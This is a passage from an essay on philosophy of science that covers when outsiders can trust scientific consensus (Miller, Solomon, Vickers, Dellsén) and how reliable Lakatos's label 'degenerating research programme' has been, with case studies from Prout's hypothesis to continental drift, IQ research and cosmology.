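- **Social diversity.** People with different backgrounds and interests share the view. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. If tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them, their money becomes a better explanation of the agreement than knowledge.

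Social calibration does not require experts to agree about everything. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality, so Miller would say their consensus covers only the mathematics and its predictions.

Jacob Stegenga disputes the need for social diversity. He thinks better methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too many perspectives may stop researchers from settling anything. Miller answers that people with similar backgrounds may not notice the alternatives they have missed. For example, biologists used to describe the sperm as active and the egg as passive, and overlooked the egg's part in fertilisation.

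All three conditions are matters of degree. Scientists whose agreement meets them poorly may still be right, because they may have excellent evidence for the claim itself. But an outsider can't treat their agreement as a further reason to believe the claim.

Apparent consilience is the hardest condition for an outsider to check. Anyone can look up who paid for a study, but it takes some expertise to tell whether researchers ignored a piece of evidence or examined it and found it worthless. Longino's requirement that a community respond to criticism is hard to check for the same reason.

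### Miller's later view

Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, keeps the three conditions but is less critical of a rival approach, which looks at how a consensus came about. The historian Naomi Oreskes, for example, asks whether a community has considered different kinds of evidence and given dissenters a proper hearing. Miller still holds his earlier objection that a good process can lead to a bad result, but he now regards the two approaches as complementary, because checking whether the evidence really agrees requires asking how scientists produced it.

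In May 2020 Israel's National Security Council formed a panel to advise on a way out of the coronavirus crisis, and most of its members were physicists who had never worked on health. Their success in physics was no reason to trust their agreement about an epidemic.

Miller rejects two pieces of advice that outsiders often hear, to do their own research and to simply trust the science. The first is not feasible, since even specialists cannot review all the evidence in their field. The second is risky. Early in the pandemic, for example, the experts advising the British government agreed that restrictions such as lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical, and the government at first imposed none. Two parliamentary committees later criticised the government for not challenging the advice. Miller grants that the committees had the benefit of hindsight, but agrees that officials should ask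 about the reasoning behind a consensus before they act on it.

### Solomon's defence of dissent

Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, denies that consensus has any special status. She argues that science has often progressed without it, and that philosophers should treat it as a special case of dissent, in which the amount of dissent approaches zero.

Solomon's theory starts from decision vectors, her term for anything that inclines a scientist towards a theory. These include empirical influences, such as a successful prediction or a working technology, and non-empirical ones, such as pride, ideology or a taste for simplicity. In her view, dissent is rational when each competing theory has some success of its own and attracts scientists in proportion to it. Consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare. Solomon argues from historical cases that fields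 have often reached agreement through an accidental combination of influences while a rival theory still had successes. Miller's account of the ulcer consensus supports her on this point. Her rule also fits the two theories of the chemical bond that Pauling and Mulliken developed, since chemists would have lost something by agreeing to drop either.

Solomon later criticised official attempts to produce consensus. Her 2015 study, as Miller summarises it in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, examined the conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health issued consensus statements on medical questions. She concluded that a conference could be useful only after there was enough evidence to support a statement and before the evidence was clear enough to make one redundant, and that the institutes usually missed this interval. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply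 that such statements can answer practical questions that ordinary research does not address, and can explain the reasoning behind the answers.

Solomon's rule is more useful to a field than to an outsider, who to apply it would have to know which successes belong to which theory. It also concerns how scientists should distribute their efforts, not which theory to rely on. So even if Solomon is right that dissent is often healthy, it doesn't follow that outsiders should divide their own confidence in the same proportions.

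### Vickers's 95 per cent

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers outsiders a definite rule. He holds that a scientific claim will last as long as science continues if:

1. the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse
2. at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact

His examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. He chooses claims broad enough to survive changes in the details, so researchers can revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. The rule gives a sufficient condition, so a claim that does not meet it may still be true.

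Vickers argues mainly from history that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned, though there have been plenty of opportunities. *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* (Branch, 2024) describes how Vickers tests this against apparent counterexamples. Many geologists once held that the continents had always been where they are now, but Vickers finds that this view had neither enough support nor a diverse enough community behind it. He concludes that the theory that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs is approaching the threshold but has not reached it.

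A clean record would be more reassuring if we knew why the rule works. In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai points out that if scientists could reach 95 per cent agreement for purely social reasons, past success would be a poor guide to the future. He suggests that novel predictions can give experts a good reason to agree. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with electrons, predicted a magnetic property of the electron to within about 5 parts in 100 million of the measured value. A false theory would be very unlikely to come so close by chance.

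Alai goes too far when he turns such figures into the probability that a theory is true. He puts the chance of a false theory leading Adams and Le Verrier to within one degree of Neptune at 1 in 180, and concludes that their hypotheses had a 179 in 180 chance of being true. This treats the chance that a false theory makes a correct prediction as if it were the chance that a theory with a correct prediction is false. If theorists tried 180 false theories at random, about one would succeed. Alai replies that theorists do not choose at random, because they have reliable methods for finding true theories. That may be so, but his conclusion then depends on how reliable those methods are, which the figure of 1 in 180 does not measure.

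Alai also accepts that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory needed to make it, and that scientists often cannot identify those parts until later. For example, the discovery of Neptune required the inverse-square law of gravity to be only very nearly true. He therefore thinks a 95 per cent consensus shows only that a claim is at least partly true. This limit matters less for a simple claim such as "smoking causes cancer" than for a detailed theory, some parts of which may be wrong.

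### Can an outsider check the rule?

To apply the rule, an outsider has to know whether agreement has reached 95 per cent. In a 2013 study of papers on climate change, John Cook and colleagues found that 97.1 per cent of the abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it. But counting abstracts is not the same as polling scientists, and a poll's result depends on who counts as an expert. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman devised an algorithm to detect consensus from the pattern of citations between papers. Critics objected that it does not distinguish approving citations from critical ones.

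*Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (Vickers 2024) recommends checking whether experts still debate the claim at their conferences. Nicola Mößner objected that a layperson would not know which conferences matter. Vickers answered that, for the extinction of the dinosaurs, the AI model GPT-4 had given him the same list of conferences that he had compiled himself. He admits that this check does not measure how widely experts agree, and he is trying to set up an institute to survey scientists regularly.

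Surveys would have their own difficulties. Branch notes that scientists do not all use words such as "fact" and "true" in the same way. The palaeontologist Kevin Padian, for example, defends evolution as firmly as the biologist Jerry Coyne does, but he worried about the word "true" in the title of Coyne's book *Why Evolution Is True*. Miller adds that if scientists started aiming for the 95 per cent, they might pressure colleagues to agree, and the figure would then lose its value as evidence.

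Confident official statements cannot replace a survey of what scientists think. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne, and two years later it quietly withdrew the claim. This does not contradict Vickers's rule, because nobody had shown that 95 per cent of the relevant scientists agreed, but an outsider could easily have assumed that they did.

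The diversity requirement is more troublesome. Nineteenth-century physicists overwhelmingly accepted claims that later turned out to be false, and Vickers says their agreement does not count because their community was a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. Branch thinks this is too easy, since the rule requires diverse perspectives, and Vickers would need to show that an almost entirely male community lacked them. Vickers also considers whether a larger and more diverse community might have agreed on the same false claims. He suspects it would have been more cautious, and cites studies suggesting that men are more overconfident than women. One of those studies was about people who trade shares, so it is weak evidence about physicists.

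Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that this reasoning is circular, because we identify lasting claims by looking for diverse communities and then decide how much diversity is enough by looking at lasting claims. Vickers replies that we can know in other ways that some claims are true. Satellites, for example, now measure the continents moving. We can therefore look at communities that agreed on such claims and see how diverse they were.

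This removes the circularity only in part. Communities that were right can show what diversity looks like when things go well, but we would also have to look at communities that were wrong to find out how much diversity is needed. If Vickers rules out each of those as insufficiently diverse, the record will stay perfect whatever happens. He is right that he can set the threshold as high as he likes, because his rule is only a sufficient condition. But the higher the threshold, the fewer past claims have met it, and the less we can learn from the record.

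Mostly modern communities meet his standard, so most of the claims that qualify have had only decades in which to fail. Newton's theory of gravitation lasted more than two centuries before it failed. Vickers also lists only 30 examples of established facts. If one in ten claims of this kind were false and had already had time to fail, there would still be a 4 per cent chance that all 30 had survived. Thirty successes would be good evidence that most such claims last, but could not show that all of them do. A fairer test would be to fix the standard of diversity now, list the claims that meet it, and see how many survive. The regular surveys Vickers wants would make that possible.

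### Why a little dissent can help

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for outsiders, agreement among 95 of 100 experts is often better evidence than agreement among all 100. People tend to conform to the groups they belong to, and the pressure is strongest when everyone else agrees. In the early 1900s, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a nonexistent form of radiation that the eminent physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered. Complete agreement may therefore be a sign that people have been copying one another.

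Dellsén imagines an outsider who already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and wants to know what to make of the other 49. There is a small chance, say 1 per cent, of groupthink, in which nearly all of the 49 adopt the majority view without examining the evidence. Otherwise each of them judges independently and is 90 per cent likely to be right. A particular division of opinion then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by:

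(0.01*a* + 0.99*b*) / (0.01*a* + 0.99*c*)

Here *a* is the chance of that division under groupthink, *b* its chance if the experts are independent and the theory is true, and *c* its chance if they are independent and the theory is false. With Dellsén's figures, support for the theory is greatest when 95 experts accept it, and unanimity supports it about as much as a majority of 86 does.

The result depends on how reliable the experts are. Suppose that under groupthink there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 agree and a 2 per cent chance that exactly 95 do. The odds are then multiplied as follows:

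| Chance that an independent expert is right | 95 of 100 accept the theory | All 100 accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 900 | about 3 |
| 99 per cent | about 1.6 | about 200 |

If each expert is right 90 per cent of the time, 49 of them will hardly ever all be right, so unanimity is suspicious. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, we should expect unanimity, and five dissenters are a bad sign. Dellsén accepts a limit of this kind. He applies his argument to theories that are more speculative or have less evidence behind them, not to matters on which experts are very unlikely to be mistaken, such as the shape of the Earth.

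Dellsén thinks that outsiders should become more confident in human-caused warming when they learn that about 3 per cent of climate scientists do not endorse it. Opponents of a consensus commonly use dissent to reduce confidence instead. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, cites the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson's observation that opponents can easily discredit an appeal to consensus by finding a few scientists who disagree. Dellsén's argument works only if the dissent is a sign that the other experts were free to disagree. Dissenters recruited by an industry would probably speak out even if everyone else were copying the majority, so their dissent is weak evidence about how the majority reached its view.

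### Which dissent can outsiders discount?

Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and campaigns that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Longino's requirement that critics respond to replies suggests one way to recognise such dissent. De Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that these dissenters usually do offer arguments, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether their responses are adequate. Oreskes would discount dissenters who act in bad faith and have a financial interest in the outcome. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that nobody can know what scientists are thinking.

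Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015 that does not depend on motives. They argued that dissent does harm when all of the following are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It protects producers from risk at the expense of the public.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

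The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. But de Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that denying that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, goes against the interests of drug companies, so the test does not cover two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Miller replies that this does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who gave only sufficient conditions, but agrees that it makes their test much less useful.

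Miller proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it fails any of three requirements. The dissenting view must come from a politically legitimate process, which would exclude massive lobbying. If the view is wrong, the resulting harm must be distributed fairly among different groups. The dissenters must also set standards of evidence that researchers can meet within a reasonable time and that do not rule out a particular result in advance.

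Legitimacy and fairness are good reasons for a government not to act on a dissenting view, but they have little bearing on whether the view is true. A company could lobby shamelessly for a true claim. Someone who only wants to know what to believe should pay most attention to the standards of evidence. People who keep demanding more proof of the accepted view, and would not be satisfied by any feasible study, give an outsider no reason to doubt it.

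De Melo-Martín and Intemann also warn against making too much of unity. If politicians refuse to act until scientists all agree, they give the public a false picture of science, put pressure on honest dissenters and set a standard that science can rarely meet. Miller does not ask for unanimity either, and says that complete agreement is itself a reason for suspicion. He applies the same test to dissent as to consensus, so an outsider may ignore dissent that is better explained by money than by evidence.

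### When the predictions keep failing

Predictions may fail even when the consensus behind them passes all these tests. Miller describes a case close to this. In 1986 radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists confidently predicted that radioactive caesium levels in the soil, plants and lambs would soon fall, but they stayed high, and further predictions failed too. The model behind the predictions came from studies of alkaline clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants cannot take it up. Cumbria's soil is acidic and peaty, so the caesium kept passing into the plants, then into the animals and back into the soil.

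The scientists were right about clay, but they applied a sound model to a place where one of its assumptions was false. A Cumbrian farmer could reasonably have kept trusting their knowledge of radioactivity while ignoring their next forecast. An outsider should first ask what the experts agree on. Vickers's rule covers the claims that scientists would call facts, but not every forecast derived from them. A failed forecast does not necessarily count against the broader claim, since it may depend on assumptions that few experts would call established.

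Sometimes the failures do count against the central claims. An outsider must then weigh them against the fact that experts who know about them still accept the theory. With the probabilities used earlier for independent failures, five failures reduce belief in a theory's core from 0.90 to 0.32. How far the experts' continued agreement should restore that belief depends on what they would do if the theory were false. If there is a 60 per cent chance that they would still agree if the theory were true, but only a 5 per cent chance if it were false, their agreement multiplies the odds by 12 and brings belief back to 0.85. If they would be equally likely to agree in either case, belief stays at 0.32. These figures are invented, but they show how two reasonable outsiders can reach opposite conclusions from the same consensus and failures because they disagree about whether the experts would change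 their minds.

Outsiders can check whether experts openly acknowledge the failures, whether support for the theory has fallen at all since the failures began, and whether anyone has tested the proposed explanations separately, as scientists can do by measuring how much caesium a particular soil holds. A community that ignores failures no longer meets Miller's condition of apparent consilience, however diverse it is. If scientists have proposed explanations but not yet tested them, an outsider should trust the theory less than before, though it may still be the best one available.

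Forecasts are also the part of a science that outsiders can best judge for themselves. A farmer does not need to understand soil chemistry to compare when scientists said the lambs would be safe with when they actually were.

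## How reliable has the label "degenerating" been?

We can also compare philosophers' verdicts on research programmes with what happened to the programmes afterwards. A recovery does not prove that the label was wrong, since Lakatos applied it to a programme's record up to that point. But he also wanted editors and research foundations to act on the label, which is sensible only if degenerating programmes seldom recover.

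### Prout and the weights of atoms

In 1815 William Prout claimed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, as it would be if all atoms were made of hydrogen. Many measurements did not fit. The best-known exception was chlorine, whose atomic weight Prout thought was exactly 36 but chemists measured at about 35.5.

Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and set about improving the methods for purifying elements. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up after years of careful measurement and declared in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. Jean de Marignac, a Swiss chemist, accepted Stas's figures but thought that some imperfection in the methods might explain them. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights might be averages over atoms that were not all the same. He was right, but Lakatos notes that his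 later theories about how to separate the atoms were false and led to no new facts.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already argued against any such idea in 1871. If some hydrogen molecules were slightly heavier than others, he wrote, the gas could be separated into a denser part and a lighter part. Nobody could do this, so he concluded that all hydrogen molecules were alike. On the other side, Robert Strutt calculated in 1901 that the odds were about a thousand to one against atomic weights lying so close to whole numbers by chance.

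The explanation came from research on radioactivity. Around 1910 Frederick Soddy concluded that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. Physicists call these variants isotopes. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest have a weight close to 37, which gives an average of 35.5, so chemists could not have reached a whole number by purifying chlorine. Soddy compared the old measurements to finding "the average weight of a collection of bottles", some of them full and some more or less empty. Even hydrogen has a heavy isotope, which Harold Urey discovered in 1931 and which makes up about one atom in 6,400.

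Prout was only roughly right. Most nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, which are the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen, and particles lose a little mass when they bind together. An atom of the lighter kind of chlorine weighs about 1 per cent less than 35 hydrogen atoms. Even if Stas had been able to separate the isotopes, his measurements would have contradicted Prout's literal claim.

Lakatos presented Prout's programme as a progressive one that chemists never had a good reason to abandon. That is hard to reconcile with his own definition. Between 1860 and 1910 the programme's supporters explained away old failures, and Crookes's new theories failed, so a chemist who called it degenerating in 1890 would have been applying Lakatos's rules correctly. Lakatos was writing with hindsight. He also admitted in a footnote that he had tidied up the programme's early history. He had credited Prout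 with seeing the anomalies and explaining them by impurities, but Prout had denied that there were any anomalies.

Lakatos wrote that the crucial step in the recovery of Prout's idea was a side-result of work in a distant research programme. Chemists who still supported the idea contributed little to that step, and those who abandoned it, as Stas did, did not prevent it. The case is therefore poor evidence that more supporters would have revived the idea sooner.

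### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that geologists had found fossils of the same reptiles and plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once connected the continents and later sunk. But continental rock is lighter than the rock under the oceans, so a large bridge made of it should not have sunk.

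Geologists objected mainly to Wegener's account of how continents move. He thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak and the ocean floor far too strong. Wegener's boldest prediction also failed. He believed that measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year. Later measurements found no such movement. The true rate is now known to be about two centimetres a year.

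Drift had some successes too. In 1923 Alexander du Toit, the South African geologist who kept developing the theory, travelled to South America to compare its rocks with those he had mapped at home, and found closely matching sequences of layers. Most geologists were unconvinced, because similar climates could produce similar rocks in different places. Nobody at the time called the programme degenerating in Lakatos's sense. But by 1940 its most precise prediction and its proposed mechanism had both failed, and its supporters relied mostly on facts that other geologists thought they could explain differently.

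Evidence from magnetism changed their minds. When lava cools, magnetic minerals in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and record its direction. In the 1950s British physicists used these records to work out where the magnetic pole had been at different times. Rocks in Europe and North America gave different paths for the pole, but the paths would roughly coincide if the continents had once been joined. Many geologists doubted that old rocks kept a reliable record.

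In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that the ocean floor itself moves. Hot rock rises at the long ridges that run through the oceans, spreads out on both sides and eventually sinks back into the Earth. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, combined this with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected the paper. The reasoning runs as follows:

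1. New rock forms along a ridge and records the direction of the field as it cools.
2. The rock then moves away from the ridge in both directions, while more rock forms behind it.
3. Each time the field reverses, the new rock starts to record the opposite direction.
4. The ocean floor should therefore have parallel magnetic stripes, in the same pattern on both sides of the ridge, and the width of each stripe should be proportional to the time between reversals.

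Surveys had already found stripes in the Pacific, but their symmetry and widths were novel facts. Other researchers were meanwhile dating the reversals from lava on land, which gave an independent timetable. The last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. If the floor spreads at 4.5 centimetres a year on each side of a ridge, the boundary from that reversal should lie about 35 kilometres from the crest on both sides, with older boundaries further out at distances that fit the same rate.

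In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic measurements from a ridge in the South Pacific. The stripes on the two sides were almost mirror images, and they matched the timetable of magnetic reversals. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had made another prediction in 1965, about the large cracks that run across the ocean ridges and seem to have pushed sections of them sideways. If the sea floor is spreading, the rocks on either side of the crack between two sections should slide in the opposite direction from the one the map suggests. Lynn Sykes confirmed this with earthquake records. By about 1968 most specialists accepted that the continents move.

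Geologists accepted continental drift before they had agreed on what drives the motion. Many had thought the lack of a mechanism was reason enough to reject Wegener, but once there was strong evidence of movement, they treated it as a problem to work on later. Jeffreys had still been right about the version he attacked, in which continents plough through the ocean floor. Continents move with the ocean floor as parts of larger plates.

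Lakatos's emphasis on novel predictions fits the reversal on continental drift well. Decades of argument about fossils and coastlines had persuaded few people in North America, but a handful of precise, confirmed predictions about the ocean floor won over many within a few years. The label "degenerating" would have helped little in forecasting the reversal, because the evidence required magnetic surveys of the ocean floor that nobody could have carried out in 1930.

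### Urbach and the IQ debate

Peter Urbach, a younger colleague of Lakatos, used the label in a bitter, ongoing dispute. In 1969 the American psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued that differences in IQ between individuals are largely inherited and, more tentatively, that genes probably explained part of the average gap of about 15 points between Black and White Americans. Other researchers attributed the gap entirely to environmental differences such as poverty, schooling and discrimination.

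In 1974 Urbach published a two-part paper that treated the environmental and hereditarian positions as rival research programmes, and concluded that the environmental one was degenerating compared with the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos encouraged the paper and actively collaborated on it. The complaint was that whenever one factor failed to explain the differences, environmentalists proposed another.

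Thirteen years later James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, published evidence that average IQ scores had risen steeply in many countries. Flynn's *Solving the IQ Puzzle* begins the story in November 1984, with a package of Dutch data that showed very large gains among young men within a single generation. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many others, which put the average rise during the past century at about three points a decade, or 15 points in fifty years. Heredity cannot explain such a change, because a population's genes do not change that much in one or two generations.

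The encyclopedia calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's methodology, since the discovery put the supposedly degenerating programme in the lead. It accepts that the methodology allows such reversals, but treats this one as embarrassing because it came so soon after a verdict Lakatos helped reach.

The IQ gains between generations show that environments can produce differences as large as the gap between the groups, but not that they produced that gap. Neither side had predicted the gains, which Flynn found in existing test records. Under the 1970 definition of novelty, then, they were not a success for the environmental programme, although they were a serious anomaly for its rival. Under Zahar's looser definition, environmentalists can claim some credit, because they had not built their theory to fit the gains and it explains them more easily than its rival does.

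Later evidence strengthened the case that the gains were environmental. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used ability tests that Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 took when they were called up for military service. Average scores rose and then fell, and the same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the trend could not have been caused by some kinds of family having more children than others.

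Urbach's verdict still had defenders after the Flynn effect became known. In *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability* (2005), Rushton and Jensen applied Lakatos's and Urbach's method to ten categories of evidence about the gap. They gave each side two points for a confirmed novel prediction, one for a result that merely fitted the theory, none for a neutral result and minus one for a failed prediction. Their totals were 17 for the hereditarian programme and −7 for the environmental programme.

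Rushton and Jensen responded to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over generations, by arguing that the gains were not on *g*, the general factor that psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. When an IQ test has several parts, such as vocabulary and block puzzles, researchers can check whether two kinds of difference are largest on the same parts. Rushton and Jensen reported that the gap between Black and white Americans was larger on the parts most closely related to *g*, whereas the gains over time followed a different pattern.

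If this is correct, it suggests that the gap and the gains have different causes. That would weaken one environmental explanation without supporting the hereditarian one, because other environmental conditions could affect a different set of abilities.

A worse problem with the scoring is that Rushton and Jensen, who acknowledged being hereditarians, chose the categories, decided what each side predicted and awarded the points. They also defined their opponents as people who attribute none of the gap to genes, while counting any substantial genetic share as a success for their own side. Their treatment of mixed ancestry shows how much the result depended on the scorer. If genes caused the gap, Black Americans with more European ancestry should have higher IQ scores on average. Two studies in the 1970s estimated ancestry from blood groups and found no such relation. A study of children born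 in Germany after the Second World War found almost the same average IQ whether their fathers were White or Black soldiers (97.2 and 96.5).

Rushton and Jensen answered that the blood groups were poor indicators of ancestry, that the German children were young when tested, that some of the fathers were North African, and that the army had rejected many low-scoring recruits. Some of these points may be fair, but they are explanations after the event, the kind Urbach's side accused environmentalists of offering. The hereditarian programme still received a point for this category. A task force of the American Psychological Association had concluded in 1996 that there was "certainly no support for a genetic interpretation" of the gap. The June 2005 issue of *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, which carried the article, also printed a reply in which the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that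 Rushton and Jensen had ignored or misread the most relevant evidence.

Environmentalists also had to explain how the environment could produce large IQ gains. Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the variation in IQ within a generation, which seems to leave little room for such gains. Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, proposed that people's abilities affect the environments they end up in. A child who is slightly better than average at basketball will play more, join a team and get better coaching, so a small initial advantage grows. Twins with the same genes tend to find similar environments, and a twin study will attribute the whole result to genes. A small environmental change that affects everyone can grow in the same way and raise the average for a generation.

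Rushton and Jensen objected that the gap between the groups should then widen as children grow up, but they found it roughly constant from age three. Other critics thought the model had too many adjustable quantities. The proposal removes an apparent contradiction, but by Lakatos's standard it counts as progress only if it leads to a confirmed new prediction. Urbach was wrong to think the environmental programme had little left to offer, but what its supporters have said since then is not necessarily all progressive.

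### Realism in international relations

Realists in political science hold that states compete for power and security because no higher government protects them. In 1979 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this competition tends to produce a balance of power, in which states build up their own forces or form alliances against whichever state threatens to dominate. Historians and political scientists then found many cases in which states instead stayed out of the way or joined the stronger side.

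Other realists modified the idea. Stephen Walt proposed that states balance against threats, which depend on a rival's intentions and distance as well as its power. Randall Schweller argued that states that want more territory or influence often join the stronger side to share in the gains. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder tried to explain why states sometimes follow reckless allies into war and sometimes leave others to do the fighting.

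Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that realism's growing collection of amendments was a sign of degeneration. Realists commonly defended their approach as more fertile than its rivals, but Vasquez replied that they had produced new versions mainly to cope with contrary evidence. If a state balances against a stronger one, Waltz's theory explains it, and if the state joins the stronger one, Schweller's does, so neither outcome seems to count against realism as a whole.

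The journal printed replies from several scholars Vasquez had criticised. Waltz objected that Vasquez had put all realists into a single paradigm even though their assumptions differ. Schweller argued that the new work refined Waltz's claim about balancing rather than refuting it. Walt thought that disagreement among realists was healthy, that Vasquez had overlooked much of their best research, and that most philosophers and historians of science no longer accepted Lakatos's criteria.

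Much of this dispute is about what belongs to the hard core. Vasquez defined it broadly, as the view that states are the most important actors in world politics, that politics between states differs fundamentally from politics within them, and that international relations are a struggle for power. All the theories above share these assumptions, so they form one series, and a long list of exceptions to balancing counts against the whole series. If the core instead includes Waltz's claim that balances of power form, Walt and Schweller are partly working on programmes of their own, which may make new predictions and succeed or fail separately.

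Each definition creates a problem for realists. If they belong to one programme, they have to explain why its members make incompatible predictions about the same alliance. If they belong to several, none of them can cite the others' successes as evidence for realism in general. A realist can avoid both problems by using one definition to count successes and another to count failures, so opponents have good reason to ask for the definition first. Lakatos gave no procedure for finding a programme's hard core. Newton's was easy to identify because he stated his laws, but political scientists rarely write down which of their claims they would refuse to give up.

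Later events have not settled the dispute. In 1993 Waltz expected Germany and Japan to become great powers with nuclear weapons, now that the Soviet Union had collapsed. Neither acquired them in the next three decades. But Waltz set no date, and a supporter can say that the theory describes a tendency that other influences may delay. Realism is still one of the main approaches in the field. This is not evidence that Vasquez was mistaken, since a programme can stay popular after it stops making successful predictions.

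### Rule-based artificial intelligence

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the label more successfully when he called rule-based artificial intelligence a degenerating research programme in the 1992 edition of a book on the limits of computers. Since the 1950s, its researchers had tried to produce intelligence by giving computers symbols and explicit rules for manipulating them. The early programs did well on small, artificial problems, but ordinary situations seemed to need an endless supply of common-sense knowledge. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, have since replaced it as the leading approach. Many researchers had once written off neural networks too. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind cannot perform some elementary tasks, such as detecting whether exactly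 one of two inputs is switched on. Networks with additional layers can, and in the 1980s researchers found practical ways to train them. Dreyfus preferred neural networks to rules but underestimated them, doubting that they would learn to generalise as people do.

### How often do degenerating programmes recover?

Only Urbach, Vasquez and Dreyfus applied the label "degenerating" to a programme whose future they did not know, and three forecasts are too few to estimate how reliable the label is. Dreyfus was right, Urbach was at best premature, and nobody can yet say whether Vasquez was right. Philosophers who describe Prout's hypothesis, continental drift or Bohr's atom in Lakatos's terms already know what happened, and can choose the dates and the series of theories to fit the outcome.

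In each of these recoveries, the decisive evidence came from research that the programme's supporters had not planned: radioactivity for Prout, surveys of the ocean floor for drift, and old test records for the environmentalists. A programme's record is a reasonable guide to what its supporters will achieve with the same methods, but not much of a guide to what someone in another field may discover. It is therefore easier to defend ending a degenerating programme's funding than forgetting the programme, because somebody has to remember Prout's hypothesis to see that isotopes explain its failures.

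Prout's hypothesis and continental drift also came back in a different form. Atoms are not made only of hydrogen, and continents do not push through solid rock. The chemists and geologists who rejected these claims were largely right about the versions they were judging, but wrong if they also concluded that nothing similar could be true. That mistake is easy to make because a hard core can be stated narrowly or broadly. Prout's narrow claim that all atoms are made of hydrogen was false, but the broader claim that the atoms of different elements are built from the same few parts was true.

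Critics who call a programme degenerating can be wrong about its decline even when they believe a better rival is available, because they can make that judgement too early or from too narrow a selection of the evidence. A better rival does seem to distinguish some correct uses of the label from a mistaken one. Neural networks took over problems that rule-based programs could not solve, and wave mechanics took over problems that Bohr's theory could not, whereas the geologists who rejected drift had only the unsatisfactory land bridges to put in its place. But Urbach also believed that the environmental programme had a better rival.

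The list of cases is selective as well. People remember the rejected ideas that later succeeded, such as Polanyi's theory of adsorption. Suppose scientists judge 100 programmes to be degenerating and only 5 recover. If historians write about 80 per cent of the recoveries and 5 per cent of the others, the books will contain 4 recoveries and about 5 failures. A reader would conclude that nearly half of degenerating programmes recover, when only 5 per cent do.

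For a fairer test, researchers could collect every programme that reviewers judged to be degenerating in a given year, decide in advance what would count as recovery, and check again after twenty or thirty years. The result would depend on how long they waited, since continental drift would have looked finished after twenty years but successful after sixty. They would also need to know whether people had kept working on each programme, because one that everybody abandoned would have had little chance to recover.

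## Is standard cosmology a degenerating research programme?

Historians can check verdicts on Prout's hypothesis or continental drift against what happened later, but nobody can do that yet for the standard model of cosmology. Nearly all cosmologists use the model, though a few critics, citing Lakatos, consider it degenerating. These critics favour a rival theory of gravity that has had some striking successes, and recent measurements have added to the standard model's anomalies.

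### Dark matter and MOND

The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, combines general relativity with two invisible ingredients, cold dark matter and the cosmological constant, Λ (lambda). Cold dark matter moves slowly and gives off no light, and astronomers infer it only from its gravity. The cosmological constant is an energy that fills empty space, keeps the same density as space expands and makes the expansion speed up. In this model, the universe is 4.9 per cent ordinary matter, 26.8 per cent dark matter and 68.3 per cent dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

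The case for dark matter grew stronger in the 1970s, when astronomers measured how fast stars and gas orbit the centres of spiral galaxies. By Newton's laws, the speed should fall in a galaxy's outer parts, as it does for the outer planets of the Solar System, but it levels off. As with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, astronomers could explain this by unseen matter or by a change to the law of gravity, and most chose unseen matter.

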